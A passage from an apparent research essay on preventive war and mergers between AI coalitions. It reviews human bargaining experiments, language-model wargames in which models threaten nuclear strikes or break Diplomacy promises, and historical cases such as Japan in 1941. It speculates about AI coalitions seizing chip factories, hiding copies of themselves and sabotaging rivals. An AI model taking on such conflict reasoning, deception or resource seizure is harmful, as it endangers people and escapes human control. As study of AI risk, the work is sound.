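Earlier experiments on promises also gave mixed results. Abbink and colleagues describe one by Kimbrough and Sheremeta in which side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. In another experiment, players fought less often after a coin toss to decide the winner, even though the loser was free to ignore it. Some people evidently do honour such a lottery, though Powell doubted that losers would.

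### Why people depart from the theory

In the basic game, a declining player who was offered the whole first pie could take 10 tokens for certain or fight, with an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 and a 20 percent chance of losing 5. Fighting was worth only one token more on average, or about three US cents, so slight risk aversion is enough to explain why more than half of the players accepted. Ten tokens was also half of the total, which many people would regard as fair. When war cost only 1 token, fighting was worth 15 on average, and declining players rejected the same offer 65 percent of the time. Fairness seems to have influenced players much less when accepting meant giving up an average of 5 tokens.

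A sense of fairness also caused fights that made no financial sense. By the second stage of the basic game, a declining player could expect only 1 token from fighting, and no rising player had offered less than 3 in total. Declining players still fought 11 percent of the time, almost always because the rising player had offered them less than half. When war was expensive, they should have accepted 7 tokens but often held out for 10. War almost disappeared once rising players learned to offer 10. The willingness to punish unfair offers led to some pointless fights early on, but it may have helped the players reach a stable peace.

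### When the total is growing

In these games, a strike decides who gets everything that follows. By contrast, *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) studied fights that affect only the current period. The experiment paired 296 students in Jinan for 21 periods. In each period, the two players split a pie evenly unless one challenged the other. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the pie, divided the rest according to strength and cost the challenger a further 1 percent. The declining player's share of the combined strength fell from 80 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end.

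The theory predicts conflict in 76.2 percent of periods, whether the pie grows, shrinks or stays the same size. The observed rates were 73.7 percent with a shrinking pie, 67.8 percent with a constant one and 58.4 percent with a growing one. Jiang and colleagues explain the difference partly by reciprocity. In their account, a declining player who expects the rival to respond in kind has more to gain from restraint if the later pies are larger.

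A more valuable future makes a preventive war more tempting, but a challenge in this game secures nothing beyond the current period. Rapid economic growth might therefore discourage small seizures by AI coalitions but make a decisive attack more tempting.

### Giving up power for a binding payment

Accepting a binding offer is easier than giving up power altogether, as a coalition must do in a merger. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) used a game with 160 students in Argentina to test whether people would give up power. A citizen decides how hard to work, and a ruler decides how much of the resulting income to tax. If the ruler cannot make a binding promise, the citizen expects to lose all the income and has no reason to work. The ruler can also give up the power to tax in return for a promised payment, but the citizen's promise may not be binding either.

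| Which promises were binding | Predicted total payoff | Observed total payoff | Rulers who gave up power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| The ruler's, with a 25% chance | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| The ruler's, with a 75% chance | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% |
| The citizen's, with certainty | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

A 25 percent chance that a promise would bind made almost no difference, although in theory it should have produced more than half of the possible gain. Galiani and colleagues describe a similar result from Bracht and Feltovich, in whose experiment one player could put money into escrow and would lose it if they took everything. Only a large deposit persuaded the other player to invest. A merger that either side could probably still escape might therefore do little to build trust.

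The theory predicts that every ruler will give up power when the citizen's payment is certain, but only about half did. Pairs in which the ruler gave up power earned 2.48 of a possible 2.5 points and divided them almost evenly. Rulers in these pairs got 1.19 points on average, compared with about 1.02 for rulers who kept power. Keeping power reduced a ruler's earnings by only about 0.17 points, but it reduced the pair's total by almost a whole point. A coalition might likewise hold on to its resources if most of the benefit of a merger would go to the other side.

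This is the closest of these experiments to a binding merger, but it omits much of what makes a merger difficult. The ruler faced no growing rival or threat of war, and the computer guaranteed the payment, so nobody had to inspect a successor or worry about hidden loyalties.

### What carries over to AI coalitions

The incentives in these experiments apply to AI coalitions better than the other features do. A coalition that expects to weaken, and whose rival cannot make binding promises, faces the same choice as a declining player in these games. The experiments support the theory's claims that early conflict is more likely when the power shift is larger, the players have a longer future ahead, the losses from fighting are smaller, and promises are not binding.

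The rates of conflict probably do not carry over to AI coalitions, because they depend on human motives. In the basic Nanjing game, people avoided about two-fifths of the wars that the theory predicted. They also fought about two-fifths of the time when the power shift was small enough for peace. An AI coalition that cared only about its expected share, and not about fairness or revenge, should follow the theory more closely, fighting more often than people did when no adequate offer was possible and less often when one was.

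Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Quek argues that people may be less trusting when a broken promise could get people killed, so the experiments may understate the commitment problem. But a real war could also destroy far more than a few tokens, and the Nanjing players fought much less when fighting was expensive, so the experiments may instead overstate how often people would fight.

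Most of these games also leave out sabotage. In March 2026, Dong and Huang registered a plan, *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, for an experiment that would let the declining player pay 2 points to improve its later odds. In one version, paying keeps its chance of winning at 60 percent instead of letting it fall to 40. The theory still predicts war, because fighting at once is worth 15 points and paying to weaken the rival secures only 13. In another version, there is more to share, war costs more, and paying raises the declining player's later chance of winning from 30 percent to 70. They predict that the threat of sabotage alone will then raise its peaceful share from 15 to 18 of the 50 points. This would be a useful test of whether a declining coalition could improve its terms by threatening sabotage.

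None of these games includes a merger that takes time to complete. Researchers could add one to Quek's game by having the computer enforce an agreed division only after several more rounds in which power keeps shifting. Varying the number of these rounds would show how long a delay people will accept rather than fight.

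## Experiments with language models

People in laboratory games care about fairness as well as money, so they may be poor stand-ins for AI coalitions. Language models are a more natural choice, and they are cheap to test. A researcher describes a situation in words, asks a model to choose an action and repeats this hundreds of times. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models responded strongly to deadlines, extra rivals, messages and binding deals. Only one of these studies assigned models the roles of a rising and a declining power, and its rules did not make their relative power shift.

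### Rising and declining powers in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

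The power-transition scenario described one state as a rising challenger and the other as an established power in decline. According to the paper's tables and notes, nine games had no deadline and three of those used a scenario about alliances, which leaves six power-transition games. Claude played in the five that are easy to identify, once against itself, twice against GPT-5.2 and twice against Gemini. The sixth would be the only game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini without a deadline, although some of Payne's notes label it a resource crisis.

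In all of these games, Payne found reasoning about acting before the balance shifted. In one, Claude played the declining power and wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further". Claude beat both other models every time, often by threatening to destroy their cities. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its power-transition games. Its most aggressive action in each game ranged from moving nuclear weapons forward to a limited strike on a military target.

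Judging by the reasoning Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 was probably the rising side in both games against Claude. A side that expects to grow stronger has good reason to wait, so the theory of preventive war would predict both GPT-5.2's restraint and Claude's attacks. But Claude also attacked when it was rising. In its game against itself, the rising copy called this its decisive moment, threatened the other's cities and won in seven turns. Claude's readiness to escalate may therefore have had little to do with whether it was in decline.

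The main weakness of this evidence is that the models may have been repeating their instructions. Claude twice cited an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. That sentence is missing from the scenario texts Payne printed, so it may come from a separate briefing for the aggressor, a role one side had in every game. The printed texts contain similar cues. The rising side reads that this is its moment to challenge the established order, and the declining side reads that appearing weak will speed its decline. If a model then writes about acting before it is too late, that mostly shows it understood the instructions.

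The decline was also only in the scenario's narrative. Neither state grew from turn to turn, and only combat changed their military strength. Δ in the strike condition was therefore zero, so a side that waited lost only what its rival took in the meantime.

The models could not make a binding settlement either. They never chose any of the eight kinds of concession or withdrawal available, even when they were losing. This may have been sensible, because the rules gave territory to the more aggressive side, but it means the games cannot show whether a declining side would accept a good enough offer. The games are slightly more informative about threats. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival backed down in the next turn after only 27 percent of them. A coalition that tried to force an early merger would at least offer its rival something in return.

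### Approaching deadlines

The other 12 games had a fixed length of between 12 and 20 turns, which the models knew. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive. It had lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but it won six of its eight games with deadlines. Claude went from six wins out of six to two out of six.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline.

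Deadlines may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. In one scenario, the side that hesitated would face annihilation, and in another, defeat would mean the end of the regime. If deadlines do have an effect, a model that seems peaceful when it can always wait may behave differently when its last chance to act is near. A declining coalition's last chance might come just before its rival finishes building its defences.

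### Fear of a first strike

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each round, two models independently choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player is to attack while the other does nothing. The second best is for both to do nothing, the third is for both to attack, and the worst is to do nothing while the other attacks. In the basic version, the players do not know how many rounds there will be and cannot communicate.

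Three other versions each changed one feature. One added a third player, another told the players there would be exactly ten rounds, and the last let them send public messages. Four models each played all four versions 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
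| Basic game | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three players | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

Power did not shift in any version, so neither player had a preventive reason to attack. The game tests the fear of a first strike together with the temptation to attack a peaceful rival. Of the 52 wars in the basic game, 51 began in the first round, before either player had seen the other act. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking would at least avoid the worst outcome.

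When the models knew that there were ten rounds, many reasoned backwards from the last. They concluded that both players should attack in the tenth round, because restraint then could bring no later reward. This removed the reason for restraint in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. A known completion date for a merger need not have this effect if the agreed weights are within the workable range, because restraint at the end then brings a reward.

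Messages reduced war even though they were not binding, as conversation did among the students in Nanjing. Some copies of GPT-5 proposed a rule that players should announce attacks one round in advance. But messages mainly prevented wars in which both players attacked, which fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks went from 25 to 27. Communication may reduce fear between two coalitions without protecting either from one that intends to attack anyway.

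Adding a third player made war more likely for every model that did not already fight in nearly all of its games. In 51 of the 65 three-player wars, at least two players attacked at the same time. If AI coalitions behaved similarly, fear of a first strike would be harder to contain with three coalitions than with two, even before any two of them began to merge.

### Unequal power and broken promises

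In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four models shared a resource for twelve rounds. The researchers made some more powerful than others by changing the order of turns and how much each could take. The models' ability to cooperate as equals did not carry over to unequal groups. But each model's power stayed the same throughout a game, and the models could not talk, punish one another or form coalitions.

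Power shifts in Diplomacy, a board game in which players capture territory to build larger armies and make alliances that nobody enforces. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes two games involving the language model Kimi-K2. In the first, Kimi-K2 played France and demanded that Italy withdraw two armies, promising to redirect one of its own in return. Italy, played by a weaker model, Devstral-Small, kept its agreements, but Kimi-K2 later invaded. In the second, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave in to demands from OpenAI's o3, which was playing Russia. o3 eliminated Turkey within about two years of game time.

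A declining coalition would have to fear broken promises and repeated small seizures like these. Two selected games cannot show how often models behave this way, or whether a model that expected such treatment would fight earlier.

### Binding deals

The best evidence on binding deals comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three games with a similar conflict between individual and shared gains. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning), the older GPT-4o and a small version of Qwen3. They were told to maximise their own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

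The researchers compared the unmodified games with several arrangements that might support cooperation. In the table, 0 percent is what players earn if nobody cooperates, and 100 percent is what they earn if everybody does.

| Arrangement | Average share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7% |
| Playing repeatedly with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners but seeing their recent record | 32% |
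| Changing partners and also seeing the records of past partners | 23% |
| Handing the decision to a mediator | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

The mediator most closely resembles a merger. Each player proposes a plan for how the mediator should act, and the players vote on the proposals. All players can read the winning plan before deciding whether to let the mediator choose for them. The plan can include a rule to cooperate only if the others have also handed over their decisions. With a mediator, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 earned between 76 and 87 percent of the possible gain.

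Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts and mediators can in principle support full cooperation. Repeated play and reputation can too, if the players are likely enough to continue and can see enough of one another's past behaviour. In practice, models that could read each other's records often failed to use them well, whereas most did well when they could bind themselves. This is encouraging for mergers, but the experiment had no waiting period before deals took effect, the experimenters enforced the deals, and no player was losing power.

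Without any arrangement, GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but with a mediator it earned only 24 percent of the possible gain. The newer models almost never cooperated without an arrangement and did much better with one. If that pattern continues, more capable models might follow the theory more closely than people do, accepting binding deals but exploiting rivals when there is no such deal. All the models in these experiments now have stronger successors, so the exact rates are not a reliable forecast.

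### How far to trust the results

Models give unstable answers to questions about war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to recommend actions in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They asked every question five times, shuffling the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the questions about escalation. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for one model to 23 percent for another. This share rose for three models when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Given this much variation, six power-transition games are too few to establish how any model behaves.

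Small changes to a prompt can also make a model escalate less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a wargame with Mistral-7B, a small and now outdated model. When they asked it to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. The added instruction was fewer than 50 words long, in a prompt of about 1,800 words.

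The setting also affects how models explain themselves. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, on crisis exercises that groups of students had already played. The models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation, with little of the adversarial reasoning common in Payne's games, but all six chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A model's stated reasons may therefore be a poor predictor of how far it will escalate.

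Imitation is an especially hard problem for this topic because models have read a great deal about the Cold War and rising powers, and probably the academic theory of preventive war as well. A model cast as a declining power can produce the reasoning that such texts attribute to declining powers, whether or not anything in the game makes early action worthwhile. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same historical framing, so the framing cannot have determined what they did. That is a fair defence of the findings about differences between models. It is a weaker defence of the finding that matters most here, because reasoning about closing windows of opportunity appeared in every power-transition game.

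Some models may not understand the game well enough for their choices to be informative. An attack by a declining player, for example, could be an arithmetic error. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studied simulated races in which companies develop AI either slowly and safely or faster but at the risk of losing their final reward. Models could recall the rules well and still be poor at tracking the state of the game and calculating expected payoffs. Responses to being ahead or behind also differed widely across the seven model versions tested, and averages hid much of this variation.

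Even a model that understands the rules is only playing a role in a text. It has no data centres to lose and no goals of its own that would suffer if its side lost. An AI coalition would have both at stake, and might have planned for the contest over months. These experiments can show that a model is able to follow preventive reasoning, and sometimes that it acts on it, but not what a system would do to protect its own goals. None of them offered a declining side the choice between fighting and merging.

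### An experiment on shifting power and mergers

A direct test would need a game in which power shifts and a merger takes time. Two models could compete for a prize that neither receives until the end, as in Quek's game. The declining player starts with a 60 percent chance of winning a fight, and each player loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize if they fight. In the first round, the players can agree on a binding division of the prize, which takes effect after a set number of rounds. Until then, either can still attack. If they reach no agreement and neither attacks for 12 rounds, a coin toss decides who makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer.

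The researchers would vary the power shift and the completion time independently. The table shows the theory's predictions for players that care only about their expected share. It uses the growth rates from the compute example, with one round per month.

| Declining player's chance of winning after 12 rounds | No merger available | Merger takes effect at once | Merger takes 4 rounds | Merger takes 12 rounds |
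| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (no shift) | Peace | Peace | Peace | Peace |
| 43% | Early war | Peace | Peace | Peace |
| 27% | Early war | Peace | Peace | Early war |

The declining player can expect 50 percent of the prize from fighting at once. Without a merger, waiting is worth 60, 43 or 27 percent on average, because the coin toss splits the savings from peace evenly over many games. In the bottom row, which is the most important, war should disappear when a four-round merger is available and return when the merger takes 12 rounds. In the middle row, the workable range for a 12-round merger is so narrow that wars might occur just because the players failed to find the right division.

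To detect imitation, the researchers could vary the story and the odds separately. Some games would use neutral language and give only the numbers. Others would describe a rising and a declining power while the odds stayed at 60–40. If models attacked in those games but not in neutral games with the same odds, they would be responding to the story. If they attacked in neutral games only when the theory predicts it, that would be much better evidence of a preventive motive.

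Before playing, each model should calculate what it could expect from fighting now and from waiting. The researchers should also swap the roles, shuffle the options and use several wordings. With 100 games for each of the 12 combinations in the table, the margin of error for each rate of war would be about 10 percentage points. That makes 1,200 games for each pair of models and each wording, which is feasible, since Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses.

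A later version could add doubt about the successor by including a 20 percent chance that the merger would secretly give everything to the rising player, who alone would know whether it did. In the game with the fastest shift, the declining player should then attack rather than accept a four-round merger, but an immediate merger could still prevent an attack.

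## What states and firms did when power was shifting

Governments have often had to decide whether to fight a rival that was gaining on them, and they had far more to lose than students in laboratory experiments or language models given a written crisis scenario. Most did not fight, although a state seems more likely to start a war when it expects its rival to grow stronger. Their restraint may be a poor guide to AI coalitions, because relative power between states usually changes slowly.

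### How often power shifts led to war

The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent found 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power dropped in the ranking by share of economic production and stayed down for at least five years. War broke out close to the change in rank in one to four of these cases, or 6 to 22 percent, according to *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a 2011 Belfer Center summary of their work.

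Most declining powers cut back instead. In 11 to 15 of the 18 cases, they gave up risky commitments, passed burdens to allies or held down military spending. They were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute, and the faster they declined, the more they cut back. If speed alone made a strike attractive, the fastest decliners should have been the most aggressive. According to Defense One (2018), a later book by the same two scholars examined 16 cases and again found that most states reacted to decline with prompt and proportionate cuts.

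These figures are only a rough base rate. Falling from third to fourth in economic output may hardly change a state's odds against any particular rival. The method also leaves out successful preventive wars, because a state that fought early and kept its rank never counts as a case of decline.

The record can also be used to estimate how many wars had a preventive motive. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 that caused more than a thousand battle casualties. The best estimate is that 29 percent of them, or about 23 wars, were preventive or pre-emptive. This is consistent with the low base rate because relative power shifted between hundreds of pairs of states over those two centuries, and 23 wars could be a tiny share of those shifts.

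Lindley counts a war as preventive or pre-emptive if a state that accepted the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. This rule cannot separate preventive from pre-emptive motives, because the data do not show how imminent the threat was. It also misses attacks by states that both wanted to change the existing order and feared decline, as Japan did in 1941.

The theory is also hard to test statistically because leaders act on what they expect to happen, while the usual data show only what did happen. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) therefore built a model to predict each state's future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. They found that a state becomes more likely to start a war against another state whose expected chance of winning a future war is rising.

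The effect may be small. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, tests the theory on pairs of states from 1816 to 2010, excluding pairs unlikely to fight each other. It measures a state's power with an index that combines population, industry, energy use and military strength. It measures a power shift by taking the ratio of the two states' scores in one year and the next, dividing the smaller ratio by the larger, and subtracting the result from 1. If one state is 1.5 times as strong as the other one year and equally strong the next, the shift is 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33.

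Pairs of states that were about to experience a larger shift were more likely to begin a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to a war. The effect was statistically significant but, according to the chapter, negligible in practice. Part of even this small effect could come from disputes causing shifts, since states that enter a dispute may recruit soldiers and raise spending the following year, which the index would record as a power shift.

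But the shifts in the data were also small, with a median of 0.05 a year. In the compute example, the declining side goes from 1.5 times its rival's strength to three-eighths of it in 12 months, a shift of 0.75. Two states moving steadily at the median pace would need about 27 years to shift that far. The chapter's estimate therefore describes the effect of slow shifts and is not a safe guide to shifts many times faster.

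The starting balance of power also seems to matter. *Unfair fights* finds that preventive conflict is more likely when power is very unequal at first, and that the approach to parity, which many scholars regard as the dangerous moment, is not especially risky. This fits the strike condition, in which a stronger declining side is harder to buy off. But Lindley's attackers had less than half the power of their targets, though his count includes weak states that expected an imminent attack. If *Unfair fights* is right, a dominant AI coalition that discovers a small but promising rival may be more dangerous than two coalitions of similar size.

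### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state that acquires nuclear weapons can change the balance of power abruptly, so its rivals face a shift closer in speed to those that AI coalitions might face. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks took place during wars that had other causes. The Allies bombed and sabotaged a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq struck each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. But Israel was not already fighting a war with Iraq or Syria when it raided an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

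Governments have also planned attacks they never carried out. In 1967, Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, and in the 1970s it asked the United States to help it attack a South African one.

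*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases up to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme. It finds that states were more likely to do so if they had fought that country before, if it was highly autocratic, and if its foreign policy diverged from theirs. The prospect of retaliation did not seem to deter them.

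That last result is surprising, because fear of retaliation did influence individual decisions. Fuhrmann reports that the United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. One possible explanation is that the data combine attacks with serious plans to attack, and a government that expects severe consequences may still consider a strike even if it may not go ahead.

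Two of the three risk factors could apply to AI coalitions. Coalitions with incompatible goals would have divergent interests, and each might find the other's decisions as hard to predict as an autocrat's. But new coalitions might have no history of violence between them, and Fuhrmann and Kreps consider such a history almost a requirement for an attack.

Fuhrmann and Kreps applied this reasoning to Iran in January 2012, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012). Israel's two raids were then the only peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran and because Iran's facilities were too dispersed for a raid to achieve much. Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, and Israel and the United States struck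 Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, which suggests that a long period of restraint can end quickly once two rivals have begun to fight. Arms Control Wonk's *Bombing Iran's bomb* traces two decades of debate about whether such strikes could work. By June 2026, Iran was citing 17 American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to *Iran demands 'zero-tolerance' on nuclear strikes* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

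Raids on nuclear programmes also give some idea of how long a strike's effects last. An Allied bombing raid in 1943 set back heavy water production in Norway by only a few months. In 1991, the United States missed some Iraqi facilities because it did not know they existed. Fuhrmann and Kreps think Iran probably dispersed its programme after seeing what had happened to Iraq and Syria. A coalition that expected an attack could also disperse its hardware and hide copies of its AI systems, which are much easier to conceal than a reactor. This would lower λ, the term in the strike condition for the chance that a war settles the matter permanently.

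### Why most shifts pass peacefully

Slow shifts in power give both sides time to adjust. Kim and Morrow argue that when states foresee a shift, the rising state gets what it wants in small steps, so its grievances do not build up and cause a major war. This works less well if power shifts faster than the two sides can negotiate each step.

Many declining powers also don't expect to fight the rival that is overtaking them. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* makes the strength of the preventive motive depend on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall and how likely it thinks a later war is. Britain had little reason to fear an attack by the United States at the end of the 19th century, and it gave way in several disputes in the Americas. In Yoder's model, a declining state that is unsure of its rival's intentions holds back even if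 the power shift is large. It starts a preventive war only if it knows that their goals are incompatible. AI coalitions might well know when their goals are incompatible. If they can read each other's goals accurately enough to merge, they can also discover that they have no common interests beyond avoiding the losses from a fight.

A rising state may be able to pay its rival to accept the change. According to *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, access to credit helps determine whether a preventive motive leads to war. In principle, a rising state can borrow against its future income and so offer more than it currently owns. A rising AI coalition could try this if a third party had resources to lend. But no lender could cover a w in the thousands, and the lender would need a way to make a much stronger coalition repay.

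Rising states sometimes limit their own strength instead. Chadefaux mentions states that have created demilitarised zones or abandoned weapons programmes to avoid attack. Such bargains are harder to make when a state needs the same weapons against other enemies or when domestic politics makes it difficult to give them up. The 1994 crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme ended in a deal that combined payment and restraint. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal only postponed the problem. It collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

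Several of these explanations usually apply at once, so it is hard to tell which matters most. For example, Britain's decline relative to the United States was slow, war across the Atlantic would have been very expensive, and the two countries had few vital interests in conflict. Of these three restraints, two AI coalitions might have only the cost of war.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States is a useful case because the records are unusually good. *Rationalist Experiments on War* includes a study of the official conferences where Japan's leaders debated the decision between July and December 1941.

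In early July, Japan's leaders were mainly concerned with the war in China and a possible war against the Soviet Union. They accepted that their plans might lead to war with Britain and the United States, but they discussed no specific plan to attack the Americans. The discussions changed after the United States cut off Japan's oil on 1 August.

On 3 September, Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told his colleagues that Japan still had a chance of winning a war, but that this chance would probably disappear with time. At an imperial conference three days later, the head of the planning board reported that Japan's liquid fuel would run out by June or July of the following year. Briefing papers for the conference predicted that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the autumn of 1942, and that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight. The conference decided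 that preparations for war should be complete by late October. In November, the leaders set a deadline of early December.

Japan's leaders considered and rejected several alternatives. Prime Minister Tojo Hideki warned in November that if Japan waited, it would have no oil for military use in two years and would become a third-class nation. According to the September briefing papers, if Japan made concessions, a stronger United States was "sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". The papers also described long negotiations as a trap that would use up Japan's remaining time. Japan's leaders were describing what is now called a commitment problem, although the word "commitment" did not yet have that technical meaning.

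Japan also hoped to reverse its decline by seizing the resources it lacked. Nagano planned to capture the enemy's military bases and sources of raw materials quickly, while Japan still could. Such a seizure affects a power's growth as well as its present strength. The same would be true if a declining AI coalition that was running out of electricity or chips captured a power station or a chip factory.

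The deadline made a settlement harder to reach. In November, the foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, told the conference that there was little room left for diplomacy, partly because the American government would need time for its own procedures. Quek calls this the truncation effect, in which a side that expects to decline quickly leaves too little time for bargaining. In a small laboratory test with 35 pairs of players, halving the time before power shifted raised the rate of war from 56 to 88 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant when Quek substituted results from later rounds. Before a merger, a declining coalition might likewise set a deadline that left its rival too little time to inspect the successor, even if both preferred the merger to war.

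The conference records show which arguments Japan's leaders used, but not whether those arguments decided the matter. Officials who already wanted war had reason to present it as unavoidable. Historians disagree about how much weight to give the army's refusal to leave China, the rivalry between the army and the navy, and fears of losing prestige. They also disagree about whether President Roosevelt intended a complete oil embargo or officials turned a more limited freeze of Japanese assets into one, and whether a compromise was still possible in the autumn. In the case study, Quek examines only whether the logic of the commitment problem appears in the deliberations, and finds that it appears repeatedly after the embargo and hardly at all before it.

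The embargo was also a response to Japan's own expansion, and the United States could have lifted it. Japan was therefore choosing between war and a deal it did not trust, which would have required it to give up some of its conquests. The theory explains why Japan preferred fighting in 1941 to fighting in 1943, but it explains less well why Japan fought such a strong opponent at all, because a weak, declining side should be relatively easy to buy off. Japan's leaders seem to have overestimated their prospects, underestimated how hard the Americans would fight back, or valued their position in China so highly that no available offer was good enough. The war ended in 1945 with Japan's unconditional surrender, a far worse result than the decline Tojo had feared.

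### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States faced a similar choice a few years later and did not attack. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American officials knew that the monopoly would end, and some public figures called for a preventive strike before it did. Fuhrmann notes that these calls continued into the 1950s, after the Soviet Union had its own bombs.

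An attack would probably not have been decisive. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. In the strike condition, c_D was high because America's allies might have been overrun, and λ was low because the Soviet Union could have recovered.

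American leaders were also unsure how much time they had before the Soviet Union built a bomb. In 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date was the middle of 1953, about four years after the Soviets actually tested one. A government that believed this had little reason to strike in 1948, particularly as its own stock of bombs was growing fast. The danger did not seem urgent until the American monopoly had already ended.

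After the Soviet test, the United States chose to strengthen itself. NSC-68, a policy paper completed in April 1950, considered a preventive war and rejected it. It said it was doubtful that an atomic attack would force the Soviet government to give in, and that Americans would generally find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. It recommended a rapid military build-up instead. President Eisenhower's government reconsidered preventive war and formally rejected it in 1954.

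The United States had the largest economy in the world and could slow its relative decline by building more and better weapons. Japan lacked that option because it could not produce the oil it needed at home, and delay would weaken it whatever it did. A declining AI coalition that can speed up its own growth is in a position more like America's, while one that depends on a rival for chips or electricity is more like Japan.

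Moral objections may also have restrained American leaders, but it is hard to say how much, because the leaders had strong military reasons to hold back too. An AI coalition indifferent to human deaths would not have such objections, though a coalition with human partners might.

In the early 1960s, as China approached its first nuclear test, President Kennedy seriously considered attacking the Chinese nuclear programme. The options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States again decided that the likely costs were too high, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Neither the Soviet Union nor China has used a nuclear weapon in war since. American leaders who feared a later nuclear war turned out to be right not to fight an earlier one, though they couldn't have known that at the time.

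### Firms that merge before their rivals do

States rarely merge, but firms often do, and economists have proposed that some firms merge early because they fear being in a worse position later. Dai also began with two corporations when introducing the idea of AI mergers.

In 2005, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson and Johan Stennek published a model of pre-emptive mergers to explain why firms' share prices often rise when they announce a merger, even though many mergers seem to reduce profits. They argue that a firm may merge to stop its partner from merging with someone else. The merger can leave both firms worse off than if no merger had happened, but better off than if they had been left out of one.

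For example, suppose three firms each earn 10 (the numbers are invented). If two of them merge, the new firm earns 18, or 9 for each partner, and the firm left outside earns 6 because it faces a stronger competitor. All three would be better off if nobody merged. But if each believes the other two are about to merge, it will try to merge first, because 9 is better than 6.

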